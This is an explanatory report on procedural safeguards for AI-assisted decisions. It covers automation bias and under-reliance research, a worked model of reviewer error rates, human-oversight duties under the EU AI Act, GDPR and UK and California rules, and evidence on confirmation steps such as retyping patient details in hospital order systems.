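# Procedural safeguards for AI-assisted decisions: confirmation, reasons and review by a second person

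## What AI-assisted decisions are and why they need safeguards

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person formally makes after seeing an AI system's recommendation, score or draft. Examples are a caseworker granting a housing benefit after reading a system's recommendation and a radiologist grading a scan with a suggested grade on the screen. The person who accepts, changes or rejects the output is the reviewer, and a decision that departs from the output is an override. In a fully automated decision, the output takes effect without anyone's agreement, as when a bank's software declines a card payment. In an unaided decision, the person works from the file alone.

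Assisted and automated decisions are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, points out that a reviewer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect automated the decision. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation". One of the agency's examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, EDPS advises organisations to presume that the system is deciding on its own and to supervise it accordingly. A person's signature on a decision is therefore weak evidence that a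 person judged the case. Procedural safeguards are rules about who decides, in what order, with what record and with whose agreement, and organisations adopt them so that the person responsible actually judges the case.

### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on wrong advice, for instance by refusing a valid claim because the system recommended refusal. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses a problem because the system did not flag it. *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, applies these terms to breast screening, where a radiologist makes a commission error by reading a normal mammogram as a suspected cancer and an omission error by passing a cancer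 as normal.

Omission errors are hard to guard against because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates error review in the main US food-benefit programme. When review depended on the AI's flags, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target fell from 21 to 17 if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them. When ordinary review of unflagged cases continued alongside, the number fell only from 27 to 25.

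The opposite failure is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct output. Researchers call a settled tendency to do this "algorithm aversion". *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces the pairing of over-reliance and under-reliance to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of "misuse" and "disuse" of automation. People may under-rely because they overestimate their own ability or because they have seen the machine fail before. The paper also distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A caseworker can distrust a system and still accept its output to save time, so a survey that finds healthy scepticism among staff does not show whether they catch errors.

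*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known measurement of automation bias in medicine. It is now historical, but people still cite its numbers. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. A purported AI system suggested a category for each one. Its suggestions were all right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

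| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped but did not fully protect radiologists from bad advice. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), though it had only five members. The figures may not apply to a clinic. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes, the researchers simulated the AI system, so the study measures how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. A 30% error rate straight after ten flawless suggestions is also an unusual pattern. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the table compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how the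 same radiologists would have done with none.

Later work with language models supports the same conclusion. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice that one group received. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, and that the group with the flawed advice did significantly worse despite their training.

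*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, found that under-reliance was the bigger problem. It pooled 10 datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people's own answers conflicted with a correct answer from the AI, they switched only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their answer 80% of the time. These two kinds of conflict made up 21% and 13% of all cases, so out of every 100 cases people lost about 14 correct answers through under-reliance and about 3 through over-reliance.

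This result differs from the mammography study's because the two measure different things. The 80% covers only people whose own answer was right, while the radiologists' scores include readers who would have got the mammogram wrong unaided. The AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, which means that in roughly 10 cases out of 100 the person and the AI made the same mistake, so no disagreement alerted anyone. Berger and colleagues' estimates also imply that AI advice raised accuracy by about 5 points when it was right and lowered it by about 5 when it was wrong. The advice helped on balance because it was right 77% of the time, although people were poor at telling good advice from bad.

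### A trial in a bail court

Laboratory tasks leave out most of the context of a real decision. The most careful field test is a randomised trial that Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA is a risk score computed by a fixed formula from a defendant's age and criminal history, so it is much simpler than a current AI model. At a first court appearance, the judge either releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told county officials in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that half of eligible defendants received a PSA for two and a half years, until the end of 2019.

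It is hard to measure whether the tool helped. If a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond, so nobody can count the needless bail decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate the difference in error rates between cases with and without the tool, even though neither error rate is known. The number of needless bail decisions equals the number of people who would have behaved well on a signature bond, minus those who got one and did behave well. Court records show only the second number. But random assignment makes the first number the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out when one group's errors are subtracted from the other's.

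They applied the method to 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75% when the judge had, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's misclassification rate, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime. The PSA's recommendations alone were less accurate than the judge's decisions, mostly because they called for cash bail for people who did not need it. There is therefore no obvious reason why following them slightly more often would make the judge more accurate.

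Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data and present the result as an illustration of their method, so it should not carry too much weight. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes the trial as the first of its kind in the field. It concludes that the wider evidence shows no over-reliance by judges, who often override such tools. That conclusion is based on a few risk tools, nearly all of them American, so it would be a mistake to generalise it to clerks working to a quota.

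AI assistance can also work well. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether creditors had met the legal requirements for winning a case against a defendant who never responded. Those with the AI assistant were more accurate and 24% to 34% faster than those without it. Adding safeguards to a tool like this can undo some of that gain, so a safeguard's drawbacks matter as well as its benefits.

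### Counting errors on both sides

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 AI recommendations to grant or refuse claims, 50 of which are wrong, and a person reviews each one. The reviewer's detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations they catch. Their false override rate is the share of correct recommendations they overturn. With a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors and misses 20. With a false override rate of 5%, the reviewer also overturns about 48 of the 950 correct recommendations.

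The office now has about 68 wrong decisions. Had it accepted every recommendation unread, it would have had 50.

In general, if the AI is wrong in a share *e* of *N* cases, the reviewer's detection rate is *d* and the false override rate is *f*, the number of wrong decisions after review is

*N* × [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*].

Review reduces the number of errors only when *f* is smaller than *de*/(1 − *e*), a threshold that falls as the AI becomes more accurate. For the benefits office, the threshold is about 3.2%. If the AI were wrong in 23% of cases, as in Berger and colleagues' data, the same reviewer could overturn nearly 18% of correct outputs before review added more errors than it removed.

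| Reviewer | Detection rate | False override rate | Errors left standing | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Running example | 60% | 5% | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| More suspicious | 80% | 10% | 10 | 95 | 105 |
| More selective | 60% | 1% | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A safeguard that only makes staff more suspicious moves them from the second row to the third. An office that counts only caught errors would record this as a success.

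The rates in the example do not understate how well reviewers perform. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI judge that rates teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and with 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. We can also work out both rates from the mammography study. When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists still gave the wrong category in 18% to 20% of readings, so they must have departed from the suggestion in those cases.

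A count of wrong decisions doesn't show how serious the errors are or how much time review takes. If the AI's 50 errors are refusals that leave families without income, and the reviewer's 48 are small overpayments, the office may reasonably prefer 68 errors with review to 50 without it. Now suppose a new rule adds two minutes per case and raises the detection rate from 60% to 80% with no extra false overrides. Over the 1,000 cases, it takes about 33 more hours of work and catches 10 more errors, or one for every 3.3 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the errors affect people and what else staff would do with the time. A claim that a safeguard works needs figures for the change in detection, the change in false overrides and the added time.

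### Four safeguards, and how they differ from design

Organisations mainly use four procedural safeguards. A confirmation step is an extra action, such as ticking a box or retyping an amount, that a reviewer must take before a decision takes effect. A judgment-first procedure requires the reviewer to record a judgment before seeing the AI system's output. A duty to give reasons requires the reviewer to state why they accepted or overrode the output. Dual review, or four-eyes review, requires two people to review the case before the decision takes effect. The second reviewer may see the first's decision (sequential review) or not (parallel review).

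All four tell people how to work, whereas a technical design requirement is a duty to build a property into the system or its interface, such as an explanation of each output or a stop button. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a design measure that changed what physicians saw on screen without adding to their duties. Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

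Some measures combine a procedure with a design feature. One example is a screen that won't proceed until the reviewer types a reason. The requirement to give a reason is procedural, since an office could impose it with a paper form, but the locked screen is a design feature that someone has to build. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar requirement, in which 65 students had to accept or reject each of eight AI writing suggestions and briefly justify each choice, while another 65 made the same choices without justifying them.

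A software lock that requires text in the reason box stops a busy caseworker from leaving it blank, but the caseworker can still type "agreed" in every case. To get actual reasons, the organisation also needs to say what counts as a reason and have someone read the answers.

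## Duties to design the system and duties to organise the work

The EU's AI Act of 2024 splits responsibility for human oversight between an AI system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a benefits office buys software that recommends whether to grant claims, the software company is the provider, whose duties concern the design of the system, and the office is the deployer, whose duties concern the people who review its output.

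These duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists sensitive uses that can make a system high-risk, such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and asylum. AI in products that EU safety law regulates, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Adding a human reviewer does not stop a system from being high-risk because, according to the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as reported in Mondaq's legal briefing *EU AI Act*, the reviewer's involvement does not change what the system is for.

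### What the Act requires of each

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties. Under paragraph 1, the provider must design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim of this oversight, under paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

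Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build a measure into the system, identify one for the deployer to carry out, or both. The locked reason box described earlier is a built-in measure, while a rule requiring a supervisor to read a sample of the reasons is a measure for the deployer.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people assigned to oversight to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

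- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, for instance with a stop button

An inspector can check whether a stop button exists and works. It is harder to check whether staff are aware of a bias, and staff who are aware of it can still rely on the output as much as before. Paragraph 4 does not mention under-reliance, although people in Berger and colleagues' data lost far more correct answers through under-reliance than through over-reliance.

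In the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer's main duty is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (Article 26(2)). The article does not specify whether support includes time. A caseworker may know the benefit rules, have completed the training and have the power to override, yet get only two minutes for each claim. Article 26(3) also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures.

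Neither article prescribes a confirmation step, a judgment-first procedure or a duty to give reasons. Article 14(5) requires dual review, but only for certain biometric identification systems. For everything else, the provider and deployer have to work out which procedures would make oversight effective.

### Whether the duties match the causes

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, argue that the Act puts the duty about automation bias in the wrong place, or at least in too few places. They start from psychological research, which has linked the bias to the design of the interface and the information on it, but also to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, the social environment and whether people are accountable for the outcome.

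Their next premise is that the provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer sets caseloads, trains staff, decides who answers for mistakes and shapes the work environment. Their last premise is that the Act mentions automation bias only in Article 14(4)(b), among the providers' duties. It follows that the provider has an express duty concerning automation bias but cannot control many of its causes, and that the deployer, which can control them, has no express duty to do so.

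The psychological premise is the least secure because much of the research predates current AI, and Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that they assume the same factors operate when people oversee AI systems. The premise about control is mostly right, though the provider's influence overlaps with that of the organisation using the system. For example, a provider that sets a fraud detector to flag 400 claims a day instead of 100 quadruples that organisation's review work.

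The Act also lets providers influence how deployers organise the work. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow the instructions. A provider could therefore recommend that nobody review more than 40 claims a day. But it has little commercial reason to, since a strict limit would make its product look more expensive than a competitor's. A deployer could also argue that Article 26(3) leaves staffing decisions to the deployer.

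The emphasis on providers comes from EU product safety law, which regulates the makers of products. The legislators did consider giving users of AI a larger role in oversight. In an opinion during the legislative process, the European Parliament called for safety by design together with oversight based on appropriate training, to overcome automation bias. The final recitals, which explain the purpose of the Act, no longer contain that passage.

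One reply is that Article 26(2) already covers automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier accept as a plausible reading. If the legislators thought the bias important enough to name in Article 14, the "necessary" training and support in Article 26 should include whatever the deployer can do to make staff aware of it. Some practitioners seem to assume this. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article by Andrews for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes awareness of automation bias as a matter for deployers, although Article 14 is not worded that way. No court has ruled on this because the duty does not apply yet.

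Even on this reading, a deployer might hold a training session about automation bias and leave the caseload unchanged. That would probably achieve little, since training in AI literacy did not protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial described earlier from flawed advice. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, told Andrews that little had been written about how to improve judges' use of AI advice, despite their professional training.

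Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a notice about automation bias cannot be enough. They would require measures that make the bias less likely, and suggest that its occurrence could be evidence of a breach. This duty is stronger than the words "remain aware" suggest, and it depends on being able to show that the bias occurred.

### Problems of proof and overcorrection

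One wrong decision does not prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the AI. An investigator would need many decisions, and ideally an experiment in which only some reviewers saw the AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that recreating a workplace for such an experiment would usually cost too much. They think courts will rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what staff had learned about the bias and how quickly they made decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) similarly identifies human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address.

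Expert evidence could still settle the clearest cases. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If the logs show that a caseworker approved 60 refusals in ten minutes, an expert could conclude that the caseworker did not properly review them, without knowing what the caseworker was thinking. Slower reviewers are harder to judge, since someone can spend five minutes on a file and still defer to the system's recommendation.

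Sometimes people also disagree about which decision was right. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is below the threshold, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer might reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such statistics, so neither the threshold nor the reviewer's opinion settles which decision was right, and nobody can calculate a detection rate without an agreed answer.

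This problem is smaller in a benefits office that applies fixed income limits, because a second examination of the file can often establish the correct decision. The difficulty of proof is therefore a reason to start enforcement with decisions that have checkable answers, but it does not justify leaving deployers without a duty.

Correction can also go too far. A provider worried about Article 14 could attach a warning to every output, encouraging staff to reject good recommendations along with bad ones. Those mistakes would harm the deployer and the people affected. As in the earlier worked example, more suspicious reviewers can catch more of the AI's errors but make more wrong decisions overall.

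Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's silence on under-reliance may reflect a preference for human error over control by machines. That preference may be reasonable when the AI would refuse a claim that a person would grant, but it is much less attractive when a wary caseworker overturns the AI's correct decision to pay. The risk of overcorrection is mainly an objection to general warnings. It is a weaker objection to the workplace measures that deployers control, such as giving reviewers more time for each case, because extra time does not push reviewers towards either answer.

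The argument also matters for systems that are exempt from the oversight duties. Article 6(3) lets a provider decide for itself that an Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system intended only to support a decision may still sway it through automation bias. They would require providers to check for this bias before claiming the exemption, though they acknowledge that whether the check would work is an open empirical question.

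### Green's case for review before deployment

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people cannot provide. He argues that such policies can also do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a flawed tool seem acceptable and allows the agency and the vendor to blame the person overseeing it when the tool causes an injustice.

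Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before deploying it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if it gained approval.

The EDPS shares part of this concern, warning in its 2025 guidance that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. But the AI Act adopts only a weak version of Green's remedy. Article 27 requires public bodies, private companies that provide public services and certain deployers in credit and insurance to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using a high-risk system. They must describe in the assessment how they will implement human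 oversight, and must generally notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Article 27 requires neither evidence that reviewers will catch errors nor public approval before deployment.

The bail trial in Dane County partly supports both Green and his critics. A county that had demanded evidence of benefit before adopting the risk score would have found little. But keeping the judge in charge had value, because the score's recommendations alone were less accurate.

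Approval before deployment also cannot decide individual cases, so even an agency with an accurate, publicly approved system needs some way to find the remaining errors. Green's argument is strongest against agencies that rely on a reviewer instead of evidence about the tool, and weaker against an agency that first tests the tool, measures how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they wrongly override the tool, and then keeps checking both the tool and the reviewers.

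### Laws that ask whether human involvement is real

Data protection law has a different starting point from the AI Act. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows them when they are necessary for a contract, when legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person consents. The restriction may not apply if a person is involved in the decision, which gives organisations an incentive to add a reviewer who does very little.

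The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case where a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a credit score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. As Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment, the question is whether the automated step was decisive, even if the person responsible for the loan had the formal and practical power to decide otherwise.

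An organisation can arguably comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. For example, a loan officer may have the right training, know about automation bias and be allowed to override the AI system's score, but in practice refuse everyone below the cut-off. The organisation may then meet all the AI Act's conditions even though the score still decides the outcome. Article 22 of the GDPR therefore requires examining what reviewers do as well as what they are able to do.

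Laux and Ruschemeier note that the required level of human involvement remains unclear, and that outsiders can hardly prove whether a person made the decision. Agreement rates are also ambiguous, because a reviewer who accepts 98% of outputs may be deferring to the system, or may have examined every case and found that the system was usually right.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. When organisations assess this, they must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act also relaxed the restriction on solely automated decisions. Organisations may now make many significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision in which the reviewer had no meaningful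 involvement is therefore often permitted with these safeguards, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records.

California's privacy regulator has adopted a more concrete test in its rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules apply when a business uses the technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who sees only a score and clicks "approve" would fail this test. A separate California law of September 2026 addresses dismissals decided by AI alone, so it also matters there whether a human was really involved.

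The Dutch data protection authority's guidance on meaningful human intervention covers the people doing the review, the technology and its design, the decision process and the governance around it. An organisation needs to ask whether reviewers have enough time, knowledge and authority to reach a different result, whether they can consider information that the system left out, and whether the screen steers them towards accepting the system's output. Someone must also be responsible for checking that the arrangement works in practice.

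Unlike the AI Act, this guidance covers design and organisation together, because the GDPR places responsibility on the controller, the organisation that determines how and why to process personal data. For an AI-assisted decision, this is normally the deployer. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider who only supplies the system usually has no influence over that processing and so does not share the controller's role. A benefits office is therefore responsible for a decision made through a badly designed screen, even though another company designed it. In practice, the office can guard against this by testing the software before buying it and writing its requirements into the contract.

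### What applies in December 2026

Most organisations in the EU must already follow the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the AI Act's oversight duties do not yet apply to them. The EU postponed those duties through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates, which depend on why a system is classified as high-risk.

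| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018 |
| UK rules on solely automated decisions | Apply since February 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 4, on staff AI literacy | Applies since February 2025; weaker since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
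| California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Duties apply from 1 January 2027 |

Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the amendments did not change the wording of the oversight articles, Articles 14 and 26. However, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit certain requirements, including Article 14, for AI in regulated products where other safety legislation provides equivalent or higher protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way. It must specify the details of any limits by 2 August 2027.

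The amendments also softened Article 4, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the burden on smaller firms as one reason for the change. The stricter wording of Article 26(2) remains, so deployers will still need trained reviewers for high-risk systems once that article applies.

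According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the AI Act covers high-risk systems already in service before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. An organisation that keeps such a system unchanged could therefore continue without meeting the Act's oversight requirements, although Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to its decisions. The briefing describes the timetable for public authorities as unclear.

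Delayed technical standards were one reason for the postponement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a harmonised standard turns legal requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the first such standard for the AI Act covers quality management, not oversight.

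The oversight standard is still a draft. The German standards body DIN published its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August, with a public comment period until 7 October. While the standards were in preparation, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued its own practical recommendations on oversight.

European standards bodies have also shortened their procedure for AI standards. Under an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that receives a positive result at the comment stage can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Providers get the standard sooner, but a flaw spotted during consultation may survive into the first edition. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development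 of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported a request for more openness in how the standards are made.

Laux and Ruschemeier had hoped that standards would correct the Act's narrow treatment of automation bias. They proposed a clause requiring providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. They described empirical testing of each oversight arrangement as a possible gold standard, but doubted that legislators or standards bodies would want to impose the cost. The draft standard partly meets their proposal. DIN's contents list includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, and overload. However, the awareness and testing clauses fit on a single page, which leaves little room for a detailed test method.

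The draft also addresses measures that deployers carry out, but its main audience is the same as Article 14's. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, describes the draft as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A benefits office could use the draft's clauses on overload and bias when planning caseloads, but would still have to choose its own review procedure and check whether it catches errors.

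## Confirmation steps

A confirmation step is an extra action that a reviewer takes before a decision takes effect. It is meant to make the reviewer look again at something already on the screen or in the file. It doesn't involve another person and usually gives the reviewer no new evidence. The forms below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

| Form | What happens in a benefits office | What it can catch |
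|---|---|---|
| Click | The caseworker presses "confirm" beside the claimant's name and the amount | A slip that the caseworker notices on a second look |
| Checklist | The caseworker ticks items such as "payslips seen" | A skipped step, if the caseworker does the check before ticking |
| Re-entry | The caseworker types the claimant's date of birth or the amount again | A wrong file or mistyped figure, because the software can compare the entries |
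| Forced wait | The "confirm" button stays inactive for a few seconds | A slip made in haste |
| Hard stop | The software refuses to process the decision | Any decision that fits the blocking rule, whether right or wrong |

### Slips and mistaken beliefs

A slip is an unintended action, such as opening the wrong claimant's file and refusing that claim. Confirmation steps are suited to catching slips because the caseworker knows whose claim they meant to decide and can compare that name with the one in the prompt.

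A mistaken belief is much harder to catch with a confirmation step. Suppose the AI system wrongly recommends refusing a claim and the caseworker believes it. If a prompt then reads "Are you sure?", the caseworker will honestly answer yes. The step would change their mind only if it sent them back to the evidence and they reached a different conclusion than the AI. Errors of commission from automation bias mostly involve mistaken beliefs, so a bare confirmation prompt is a weak defence against them.

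### Clicking and retyping in hospitals

The best comparison of two confirmation steps comes from hospitals, where clinicians sometimes order a drug or test in the wrong patient's electronic record. These errors are hard to count because staff rarely report them. Estimates based on voluntary reports had been about nine a year in an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*.

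In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) first developed a better measure of these errors. They searched the records for orders that a clinician placed, cancelled within 10 minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. In interviews, the clinicians confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders.

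They then ran a randomised trial from December 2010 to June 2011, with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click to verify them. Another group had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. A control group had no prompt.

The click reduced the odds of a cancelled and reordered prescription or test by 16% (odds ratio 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98). Retyping reduced them by about 40% (odds ratio 0.60, interval 0.50 to 0.71). The intervals do not overlap, so retyping was very probably more effective, plausibly because people can click without reading but have to know or look up a patient's age to type it.

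The measure includes only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes. Unnoticed errors are the most likely to harm patients, and the trial provides evidence about them only if their causes are similar to those of the corrected errors.

Retyping also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman's trial. If retyping removes 40% of 58 errors per 100,000 orders, it prevents about one error per 4,300 orders. With one order per session, that would take almost eight hours of clinicians' time per error prevented, and less if they usually place several orders per session.

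A forced wait took less time per error averted where errors were more common. In a study at five emergency departments in New York City, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds before confirming the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. The delay added about two minutes to a shift, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each error averted.

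Changing the design of the record can prevent some of the same slips without adding a step. *Our Impact* describes a neonatal unit that replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with more distinctive ones such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, though this was a before-and-after comparison rather than a randomised trial. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of over 2.5 million orders, also found fewer wrong-patient orders for patients whose photographs appeared on the screen. Organisations that want to prevent wrong-file errors should therefore consider making files easier to tell apart before adding a prompt to each one.

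### What carries over to AI advice

None of these studies involved AI advice. They support using re-entry against slips that occur in AI-assisted work, such as approving a recommendation in the wrong file. They don't justify expecting a 40% reduction in errors caused by automation bias, because a caseworker who trusts a wrong recommendation has no correct answer in mind to compare it with.

Re-entry can still help if the caseworker has to take the information from the original evidence. Suppose an AI system misreads a claimant's monthly income on a payslip as €2,400 instead of €1,400 and recommends refusal on that basis. If the caseworker has to retype the income from the AI's summary, they will type 2,400 and the error will remain. If they have to enter the income from the payslip, the software can detect the mismatch even when they suspect nothing.

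This works only for facts that the caseworker can copy and the software can compare. It would not help if the system read the payslip correctly but applied the wrong income limit. A judgment-first procedure applies the same idea to the whole decision instead of one figure.

### Why people dismiss prompts

Habituation means that people respond less to a signal the more often they encounter it. The usual evidence for it is how often doctors dismiss electronic drug interaction warnings. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that doctors dismissed 90% of warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found a rate of 79.8% in a preprint review of 44 studies, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

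A doctor may dismiss an alert because they already know about the interaction and plan to monitor the patient, so a high dismissal rate does not in itself show carelessness. In O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of dismissals that assessors judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, which makes the average dismissal rate a poor guide to how many real dangers doctors missed. Ray and Wilson (2026) report that researchers' criteria for identifying "alert fatigue" are poorly defined.

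Warnings can be useful even if doctors dismiss 90% of them, because the other 10% may still lead to safer prescriptions. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing.

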